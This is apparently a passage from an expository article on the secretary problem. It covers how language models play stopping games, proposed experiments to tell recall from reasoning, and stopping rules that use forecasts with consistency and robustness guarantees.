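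Even a hint did not always help. In one run with the 0.6 pattern and a vague hint, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed its earlier results before the ninth game. It listed five winning scores, all between 0.62 and 0.73, and four losing scores that it had accepted, all between 0.44 and 0.53. The ninth game then opened with 0.70. Claude noted in its reasoning that the optimal rule would skip about the first 37% of candidates, and also that 0.70 was high compared with earlier winners. It passed on the 0.70, which was the best score in the game, and ended up with about 0.18.

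Claude could have made the right choice without working out the threshold. Three of the five winning scores it had listed were below 0.70, so this score had a good chance of being the best. The 37% rule is for someone who can't tell whether a score is high, but Claude could tell after eight games. In the tenth game it planned to use a cutoff rule, skipping the first few scores and then taking the first one that beat them all. It ended up with about 0.54, when the best score was 0.73.

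Claude won four of the ten games in this run. The run's summary describes games with 10 scores instead of 20, and the best cutoff rule for 10 scores also wins about four games in ten. A single run can't establish a win rate, but the result is what one would expect from a model that played the textbook rule and learned nothing from earlier games.

GPT-4o had a different problem with another pattern, in which the best score came first in the first game, second in the second game, and so on. With a vague hint, it won three of ten games and totalled 5.93 points, but when the prompt described the pattern, it won none and totalled 2.21. A cutoff of 3 would have won about four of these games on average if the other scores were in random order, because the best score appears once in each of the ten positions. Mittal and colleagues found several patterns, in this and other games, where a full description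 lowered a model's score. They suggest that the models focused too much on following the description and neglected the game itself.

Each combination of model, pattern, prompt and feedback had only five runs, or 50 games, so its win rate has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points. The transcripts are better evidence of what went wrong than of how often such mistakes happen. Much stronger models are now available and may not make the same mistakes.

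### Training a small model on the game

Mittal and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small model with about eight billion parameters, to play the game. Their method has the model make eight attempts from the same starting point, then makes the choices in the better-scoring attempts more likely. They trained one copy on single games and another on sequences of ten. The second copy's reward was the total over all ten games, so it could gain from using an early game to learn about later ones.

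The researchers tested both copies on the three patterns from training and on one they had held back, with 50 sequences for each pattern.

| | Before training | Trained on single games | Trained on sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, practised patterns | 4.58 | 7.07 | 7.60 |
| Last game, practised patterns | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Change from first game to last | +15% | +3% | +24% |
| Total, held-out pattern | 4.33 | 4.43 | 4.31 |
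| Last game, held-out pattern | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.38 |

Most of the improvement on practised patterns, about 2.5 of the 3.0 points, came from training on single games, which can't teach a model to learn from earlier games. A player without memory can do well on some of these patterns. Suppose the scores either fall or have the best in second place. A player who accepts the first score if it is above 0.85, and otherwise takes the second, wins about 93% of games when the scores are spread evenly.

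The extra half point from training on sequences is also hard to interpret, because that copy played ten times as many games in each training step. The change within a sequence is better evidence. The copy trained on single games earned about 0.70 in its first game and 0.72 in its last. The copy trained on sequences went from about 0.63 to 0.78, so it seems to have learned something from the earlier games.

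None of this carried over to the held-out pattern, where the three totals are within 0.12 of each other. The paper describes this pattern in one section as rising scores and in another as the best score coming last, with rising scores among the practised patterns. Under either description, a player who always waits for the last score earns all 10 points. If the second is correct, the model had practised waiting to the end but didn't do it when the best score came last in a different pattern. The secretary game was the only one of six kinds of game in which training on sequences did worse on a held-out pattern than training on single games.

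The untrained model was already far from the 1/e rule. It averaged 4.58 points on the practised patterns, while a cutoff of 7 would average at most about 3.2, whichever set the researchers used.

In a further experiment, one copy trained on sequences from four kinds of game, including secretary games where the scores fell or the best came second. It totalled 9.54 on those two patterns, earning about 0.70 in the first game, 0.93 in the last and close to 0.99 on average in between. A player without memory could not total that much on evenly spread scores, so this copy must have used the first game or two to work out which pattern it was facing. It had practised both patterns, though, and a copy that trained only on the other three kinds of game totalled 4.84 in the secretary game, barely more than the untrained model's 4.76.

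The researchers also let one model play the first few games and another finish the sequence, which separates how well a model gathers information from how well it uses it. When the copy trained on sequences replaced the one trained on single games, the reward in the remaining secretary games rose by 9% to 40% if the new copy played the early games, and by 12% to 33% if it played the later ones. Information is hard to gather in this game because a player who accepts a score early never sees the rest.

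### The missing rank-only test

Mittal and colleagues built their games on TextArena, an open collection of text games for language models. The original list of games in *TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) doesn't include the secretary problem. The collection had grown to more than 100 games by October 2025, according to *textarena 0.7.4* (Guertler, 2025). A secretary game may be among the additions, but there seem to be no published results for one. There also seem to be no published results for the strongest models of late 2026 on any version of the problem.

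TextArena rates models by how they do against each other, because Guertler and colleagues expect models to keep reaching the maximum score on tests that have one. The secretary problem is useful as a benchmark mainly because it has a fixed maximum. A relative rating can show that one model plays better than another, but not that both accept too early.

A direct test would take fairly few questions. In the rank-only version, the right choice depends only on the applicant's position and whether they are the best so far, so an experimenter can describe each position to the model and ask what it would do. Asking 100 times about a best-so-far applicant in each of 20 positions takes 2,000 questions. With full games, an experimenter would need about 4,000 of them, or nearly 60,000 decisions with 20 applicants, to distinguish a rule that rejects the first half of the applicants from the optimal one.

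The answers give the win rate without any games. If the model accepts a record in position k with probability aₖ, and never accepts anyone else before the last applicant, its win rate is

(1/n) × [a₁ + a₂(1 − a₁) + a₃(1 − a₁)(1 − a₂/2) + …]

Each new term has one more factor of the form 1 − aⱼ/j, which is the chance that the model continues past position j. For example, a model that rejects the first applicant, accepts a fifth of the records in positions 2 to 7, and accepts every later record wins 32.7% of games with 20 applicants, compared with 38.4% for the optimal rule. This model stops within the first seven positions in 28% of games, which the optimal rule never does.

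A model might answer isolated questions differently from questions at the end of a long game, so the experimenter should also run some complete games to see whether the model can keep track of records by itself. Errors in noticing a record and errors in deciding what to do about it need different remedies. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a game where players try to find a biased button. It compares people and models with an optimal agent, and separates their losses from poor sampling and from poor inference.

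### Knowing the rule and using it

The 37% rule almost certainly appears in a language model's training data, which could mislead an experimenter. The model might state the rule correctly but still accept a candidate too early, or it might apply it in a game where the rule doesn't hold, as Claude seems to have done in its ninth game.

Work on related tasks suggests that the first kind of failure is common. *The Art of Knowing When to Stop* (Zhang and Zhao, 2024) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-70B with 210 people on a game about alien crystals. At each of ten steps, the player either collects the value of a crystal or tries to fuse two crystals into a more valuable one. The best plan is to fuse up to a certain step and collect from then on. When fusion worked 80% of the time and tripled the value, the best step to switch was 9, but GPT-4 and Llama most often switched at step 5. About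 a third of the people switched at the right step.

Giving the models the formula for the best switching point and an example of perfect play wasn't enough. They did much better when the prompt also explained the example's moves. Even then, they tended to start close to the optimum and drift away from it over the seven rounds, whereas people gradually approached it.

This game has little in common with the secretary problem. The player knows the odds of success from the start and doesn't have to compare each new option with earlier ones. Failed fusions waste time, but the player keeps the best crystal found so far. The result is evidence about whether models can follow a stopping formula, though the models tested are now old.

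*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, October 2026) found a similar gap in newer models. The researchers gave seven agents questions to answer with a search tool that sometimes stopped returning anything useful. When asked separately about results from a failing tool, the agents they asked called them useless 97% to 100% of the time, but the agents mostly kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents gave an answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one unprompted, though it got 114 right when the researchers made it answer.

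Writing a stopping rule into the prompt helped only partly. The rule worked when the surrounding software enforced it by making the agent answer after five results it had judged useless. Telling the smaller models their step limit made them stop at that limit, and doubling it moved their answers from the eighth step to the sixteenth.

These agents also faced a different decision from the employer's. They could answer from memory at any step, so continuing took time but didn't remove an option, and a broken tool might recover. They erred by continuing too long, while people who see only ranks usually stop too soon, so the study gives no reason to expect late stopping in the secretary problem. Its method would still transfer well. Zhang and colleagues put their extra questions to a copy of the conversation, so the questions didn't affect what the agent did next. In the secretary problem, an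 experimenter could ask such a copy for the chance that the present record is the best of all and the chance of winning by going on. For a record in position 5 of 20, the correct answers are 25% and 38.4%. If a model gives both answers and still accepts the record, the error is in its choice rather than its estimates. An answer of 60% to the first question would show that it had misjudged the odds.

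Disguising the game shows whether a model depends on recognising it. Goldstein and colleagues did this for people with their evil dictator. For language models, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, reworded three standard psychological tests and changed the payoffs to make the models less likely to repeat remembered answers. The five models often did better than the 360 people tested, but none of the tests involves permanently rejecting an option.

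A prompt's wording can also help a model recall a method. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on choosing between buttons with unknown payouts. Some prompts described the choices as advertisements, partly because the standard algorithms are common in advertising and the description might help the model recall them. The only setup that explored well combined GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a request to reason step by step and a ready-made summary of past results. With the summary, the model didn't have to tally past results itself, much as the running maximum meant the trained networks didn't have to track the best value so far.

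Experimenters can measure how much the name "secretary problem" helps a model by giving it the same rules with and without the name. If the model starts accepting records at position 8 of 20 only when the prompt includes the name, it is probably relying on recall.

A capable model may recognize the secretary problem even when it is disguised, so changing the rules is a clearer test of whether the model is reasoning or reciting. With 20 applicants, a model that applies the 37% rule by rote will keep a cutoff of 7 even when the rules change. A model that works out each game will lower its cutoff when interviews cost something and raise it when the employer can go back to a rejected applicant. Many of these variants also have published solutions that a model could recite, so the experimenter should choose unusual costs and probabilities and calculate the best cutoff for them.

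## Adding learned predictions without losing the guarantee

An employer might have a model that reads applications and forecasts how good each applicant will be. With good forecasts, the employer doesn't need to follow the 1/e rule and reject a third of the field just to learn what a strong applicant looks like. But forecasts can be badly wrong, for example because applicants lie on their CVs. Since 2020, researchers have designed stopping rules that do better with a good forecast and still have a guarantee with a bad one, though that guarantee is below 1/e.

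### Consistency and robustness

*Secretary and Online Matching Problems with Machine Learned Advice* (Antoniadis, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem using the example of someone selling a laptop online, where buyers' offers take the place of applicants. The website forecasts that the highest offer will be $900. If the forecast is right, the seller can wait for an offer close to $900 and get almost the best possible price. If the best offer is only $500, the seller will refuse it and keep waiting.

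A stopping rule's *consistency* is its competitive ratio when the forecast is exactly right, and its *robustness* is the competitive ratio it guarantees however wrong the forecast is. Both usually refer to value here, not to the win rate. Waiting for the forecast value has a consistency of 100% and a robustness of zero. The 1/e rule ignores the forecast, so both are 1/e. No rule can have a robustness above 1/e, because a forecast may contain no information, which leaves the employer with the original problem.

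A crude compromise is to toss a fair coin to decide whether to trust the forecast completely or follow the 1/e rule. This has a consistency of 68.4% and a robustness of 18.4%, which a better design should beat.

### A forecast of the highest value

Antoniadis and colleagues use a forecast of the highest value, but not of who has it. Their rule has three phases:

1. Reject everyone up to an early cutoff.
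2. Until a late cutoff, accept the first applicant who beats everyone from the first phase and is also above the forecast minus a safety margin, λ.
3. After the late cutoff, ignore the forecast and accept the next record.

The user chooses λ and a second parameter, c, which sets the robustness at 1/(ce). A larger c weakens the guarantee but increases the gain from a good forecast. The early and late cutoffs are the two points, one on each side of 1/e, where the win rate in long games is 1/(ce). For c = 2, they are 6.9% and 79.3%.

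Both cutoffs protect against bad forecasts. If the forecast is far too high, nobody qualifies in the middle phase, and the rule becomes a cutoff rule that rejects the first 79.3% of candidates. If the forecast is far too low, it excludes nobody who beats everyone in the first phase, and the rule becomes one that rejects the first 6.9%. In either case, the rule wins 18.4% of the time.

If the forecast misses the highest value by η, and η is less than λ, the rule guarantees at least this share of the highest value:

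(late cutoff − early cutoff) × (1 − (λ + η)/highest value)

The chance that the best applicant arrives in the middle phase equals the difference between the cutoffs. When this happens, the rule accepts either that applicant or someone worth at most λ + η less.

Suppose the seller of the laptop uses c = 2 and a margin of $50, so an offer must exceed $850 in the middle phase. If the best offer is $880, the forecast is off by $20, and the formula guarantees an average of 0.724 × $810, or $587. The 1/e rule guarantees only $324. The formula's figure is low because it leaves out the last phase. Counting the games in which the seller gets the best offer in that phase raises the average to at least $770.

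If the best offer is $500, no offer reaches $850. The seller refuses the first 79.3% of buyers and takes the next record offer, which guarantees an average of $92. The 1/e rule guarantees $184, so trusting the bad forecast halves the guarantee.

| c | Middle phase | Exact forecast, by the formula | Exact forecast, counting the last phase | Any forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 11.2% to 70.7% | 59.5% | 84.0% | 24.5% |
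| 2 | 6.9% to 79.3% | 72.4% | 90.8% | 18.4% |
| 4 | 2.5% to 90.3% | 87.8% | 97.0% | 9.2% |

The exact-forecast columns assume a very small margin. For c = 2, the rule is as robust as the coin toss and much more consistent.

The guarantee falls sharply when the error reaches the margin. With a forecast of $900 and a margin of $50, the seller is guaranteed an average of at least 90% of the best offer if that offer is $851, but only 18% if it is $849. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) calls an algorithm brittle if an arbitrarily small error can cause such a drop. The three-phase rule becomes brittle if the margin is zero, because a forecast one cent too high then rules out every offer in the middle phase. Antoniadis and colleagues suggest drawing the margin at random, which makes the decline gradual.

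### Forecasts of every value

In *The Secretary Problem with Predictions*, Fujii and Yoshida (2023) give the employer a forecast of each applicant's value. The employer plans to hire the applicant with the highest forecast, but checks each forecast against the actual value as applicants arrive. If a forecast is wrong by more than 64.6% of the actual value, the employer switches to a cutoff rule and hires the next applicant who arrives after the first 31.3% of the queue and is better than everyone before them.

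If ε is the largest error of any forecast, as a share of the actual value, the competitive ratio is at least

the larger of 0.215 and (1 − ε)/(1 + ε)

The employer doesn't need to know ε. The guarantee is 100% with exact forecasts and 81.8% if every forecast is within 10%. It stays above 1/e as long as every forecast is within about 46%. With very bad forecasts it falls to 21.5%, which is about two-fifths below 1/e.

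The second term covers the worst case when the employer never switches. Suppose the best applicant is worth 100 but has a forecast of 90, while another is worth 82 and has a forecast of 90.2. Both forecasts are within 10%, but the employer hires the applicant worth 82 whatever order the applicants arrive in. The win rate is therefore zero, even though the employer gets 82% of the highest value. Fujii and Yoshida point out that maximising value and maximising the win rate are equivalent without forecasts but not with forecasts.

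The cutoff of 31.3% is a compromise between different kinds of error. Suppose the applicant with the highest forecast is worthless and every other forecast is right. To hire the best applicant, the employer must meet the worthless one first, or the switch comes too late. The best applicant must also arrive after the cutoff, with no acceptable record between the cutoff and that arrival. For a cutoff of τ, the chance of hiring the best applicant is then τ(1 − τ), which is 21.5% at τ = 31.3%. A later cutoff would raise it.

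If the only large error is that the best applicant is far better than their forecast, the employer hires that applicant only if they arrive after the cutoff and before the applicant with the highest forecast. The chance of this is (1 − τ)²/2, or 23.6%, and a later cutoff would lower it. Fujii and Yoshida searched numerically over cases like these to find the best setting.

### Limits on robustness

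Fujii and Yoshida proved that no rule can always hire the best applicant when forecasts are exact and still guarantee 1/e when they are bad. For rules that are given only the order of arrival and make no random choices, their proof uses four applicants. Applicant 1's forecast is by far the highest and is always right. The other three have low forecasts, but any of them may turn out to be vastly better than applicant 1. If applicant 1 arrives before any error has appeared, the rule must hire applicant 1, because all the forecasts may be right.

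Suppose only applicant 2's forecast is wrong. To guarantee more than a 25% chance of hiring the best applicant, the rule must hire applicant 2 in at least 7 of the 24 possible orders. It can't do so in the 12 orders where applicant 1 comes earlier. Applicant 2 comes first in six of the other 12, and the remaining six aren't enough, so the rule has to hire applicant 2 when they come first. The same argument applies to applicants 3 and 4. But if all three forecasts are wrong, this rule always hires whoever comes first, so it hires the best of the four only a quarter of the time.

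This argument doesn't necessarily apply to rules that make random choices. For those rules, Fujii and Yoshida found a limit of 34.8% by computer, and Choo and Ling's *A short note about the learning-augmented secretary problem* (2024) lowered it to one third with a proof that uses three applicants, A, B and C. The forecast is that A is the best, but in nearly all cases B and C are worth far more than A, and one of them is worth many times as much as the other. If A arrives first, the rule has to accept, because the forecast may still be right, and it gets almost nothing. If B or C arrives first, that applicant's value shows that the forecast was wrong but not whether the other one is better, so the rule has an even chance of choosing correctly. B or C arrives first in two-thirds of cases, and the rule succeeds in half of those, which is one third of all cases.

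The best rule found so far is still well short of this limit. Karisani, Daneshvaramoli and colleagues, in *The Secretary Problem with Predictions and a Chosen Order* (2026), raised the robustness from 21.5% to 22.1% with a rule that, after a switch, sometimes refuses the applicant with the highest forecast. As of November 2026, the best possible figure was known only to be between 22.1% and 33.3%.

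### Choosing the order of the interviews

Karisani and colleagues also consider an employer who sets the interview schedule, as many employers do. An adversary can easily defeat a schedule ordered by forecast. If the applicant with the highest forecast comes first, the employer hires them and never meets a much better applicant with a low forecast. If the applicant with the highest forecast comes last, the employer may turn down everyone else while waiting for someone who proves worthless.

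The rule places the applicant with the highest forecast 64% of the way through and arranges the others at random. After a forecast error of more than 58%, it switches to a cutoff rule with a cutoff of 37%. If the applicant with the highest forecast is the best so far after the switch, the employer hires them with probability 27% if their own forecast caused the switch and 46% if an earlier one did. If the employer always hired this applicant, it could never hire the best one in cases where this applicant is really second best by a wide margin and has the only bad forecast.

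This rule has a consistency of 100% and a robustness of 26.2%. Choo and Ling's limit of one third assumes a random order, and nobody knows whether a similar limit applies when the employer chooses the order.

### A forecast of one gap

Braun and Sarkar (2024), in *The Secretary Problem with Predicted Additive Gap*, ask how little information is enough to beat 1/e. They use a forecast of the difference between the highest value and the kth highest, for some k. If this gap is 70, the best applicant must be worth at least 70, assuming values can't be negative. Their rule rejects the first 20% of applicants, then accepts the first who beats everyone so far and is worth at least the gap.

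Given the exact gap, the rule guarantees 40% of the highest value, even if the employer doesn't know k. If the kth highest value is less than half the highest, the gap is more than half the highest, so anyone the rule accepts is worth more than half of the best. If the kth highest value is at least half the highest, any of the top k applicants is worth at least half of the best. No rule given the exact gap can guarantee more than 57.4%, because when the gap between the top two is zero, the problem becomes the game where choosing either of the two best applicants counts as a win.

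However, a small forecast error can make the gap rule fail. Suppose the worst applicant is worth nothing and the employer has a forecast of the gap between best and worst. The true gap then equals the highest value, so a forecast even slightly above it makes the rule reject everyone. A safer version drops the gap requirement after 40% of the queue, which gives a consistency of 38.3% and a robustness of 18.3%. This is a poor trade-off, since the employer loses half of the 1/e guarantee to gain 1.5 percentage points when the forecast is exact. Braun and Sarkar acknowledge that tossing a coin between the original gap rule and the 1/e rule does about as well. The employer can do better if the error is known to be at most E, because subtracting E from the forecast guarantees 40% of the highest value minus 2E.

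### Advice of known reliability

Dütting and colleagues return to the win rate and assume that the employer knows how reliable the advice is. Each applicant arrives with a signal, such as a reference letter or a test score. A linear program finds the best rule. Each variable is the chance that the rule accepts a best-so-far applicant with a particular signal at a particular position, and the program maximises the chance of hiring the best applicant overall. Its constraints ensure that the rule can accept someone only if it has not already accepted anyone.

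The best rule needs only the current record's position and signal if two conditions hold. Later signals must not change the information the employer has when judging an applicant, and a record's chance of being the best overall must not depend on earlier applicants' signals. Under these conditions the best rule is usually a threshold rule, which sets an earliest acceptable position for each signal, but this isn't guaranteed. Dütting and colleagues give an example where the best rule has another form, and a further test that works backwards through the queue.

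In one version of the secretary problem, each applicant brings a letter stating whether they are the best of all, and each letter is right with probability p. The optimal rule has two cutoffs. After the first, it accepts an applicant who is better than everyone before them and has a favourable letter. After the second, it accepts any applicant who is better than everyone before them, regardless of the letter.

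| Letters that are right | Cutoff with a favourable letter | Cutoff with an unfavourable letter | Win rate in long games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36.8% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| 60% | 26.1% | 51.3% | 39.2% |
| 80% | 13.8% | 77.9% | 55.1% |
| 90% | 7.8% | 89.5% | 70.1% |

Letters that are right half the time contain no information, so the rule reduces to the 1/e rule. The win rate rises slowly at first, and letters that are right 60% of the time add only 2.4 percentage points.

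These win rates depend on knowing p. If the employer believes that 80% of letters are right but they are no better than coin tosses, the rule wins 27.2% of the time instead of 55.1%. If every letter is wrong, it wins 3.4%. The rule is optimal for the assumed reliability, but it isn't designed to protect the employer if that assumption is false.

### More than one hire

*Constrained Online Selection with Predictions* (Beyhaghi, He and Musco, 2026) extends the switching idea to matroid constraints, where only some combinations of hires are allowed. If the best applicant has the only bad forecast, they trigger the switch. Handing them to an ordinary algorithm that uses a cutoff rule means they are always rejected, because a cutoff rule always rejects the first applicant it sees.

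In their solution, when an applicant triggers the switch, the employer accepts that applicant with probability 1/(1 + e), or 26.9%, if the constraint allows it. Otherwise the employer rejects the applicant and runs the ordinary algorithm on later applicants. These applicants still arrive in random order, so the algorithm keeps its 1/e guarantee. The method has a consistency of 100% and a robustness of 13.4% for every matroid. It has the same guarantees for matching arriving buyers to goods and for filling a knapsack with divisible items.

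The tradeoff is much worse when items are indivisible. Any knapsack algorithm that gets 95% of the optimum with exact forecasts can guarantee at most 5% with bad ones. Tossing a biased coin to decide whether to trust or ignore the forecasts is then optimal up to a constant factor.

An employer with many identical posts gives up much less. In *Multiple-Choice Secretary Problem with Predictions*, Yuan, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove that an employer with k posts loses at most 32/√k of the optimum, or 4ε if that is smaller. With a million posts and terrible forecasts, the guarantee is 96.8% of the optimum, compared with 99.5% for the best-known algorithm that uses no forecasts. With fewer than about a thousand posts, though, 32/√k is more than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless the forecasts are good.

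### Testing a learner that has forecasts

| Forecast, for a single hire | Consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| One gap | 38.3% | 18.3% |
| Highest value, c = 2 | 90.8% | 18.4% |
| Every value, random order | 100% | 22.1% |
| Every value, chosen order | 100% | 26.2% |

Researchers designed all of these rules by hand and proved their guarantees. A trained model may supply the forecasts, but it doesn't decide when to stop. The figures therefore show what an agent could achieve with a forecast, but they aren't evidence that a trained agent would achieve it.

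The impossibility results apply to trained agents. If an agent always gets the highest value when its forecasts are exact and candidates arrive in random order, then on some combination of values and forecasts it must average at most about a third of the highest value. Adding random noise to the forecasts might never produce that combination, so a good average score on noisy forecasts doesn't establish that the agent is robust.

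Ordinary training also gives an agent little reason to become robust. Suppose the forecast of the highest value is exact in 95% of training games and far too high in the rest. An agent that waits for the forecast value earns about 95% of the highest value on average, while the three-phase rule with c = 2 guarantees only about 87%. A network that learns its whole policy from average reward should therefore learn to rely on the forecast, and it would get almost nothing if the forecasts later became unreliable. Adversarial training, which Zuzic and colleagues used on other online problems, might prevent this by searching for the forecasts that hurt the agent most.

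An experimenter could first test an agent on the two kinds of error that pull Fujii and Yoshida's cutoff in opposite directions. In one set of games, the applicant with the highest forecast would be worthless, and in the other, the best applicant would have a low forecast. An agent that always trusts the forecasts would do badly in both sets. An agent would be worth testing on harder cases if it averaged more than 22.1% of the highest value in each set and still always got the highest value when the forecasts were exact.
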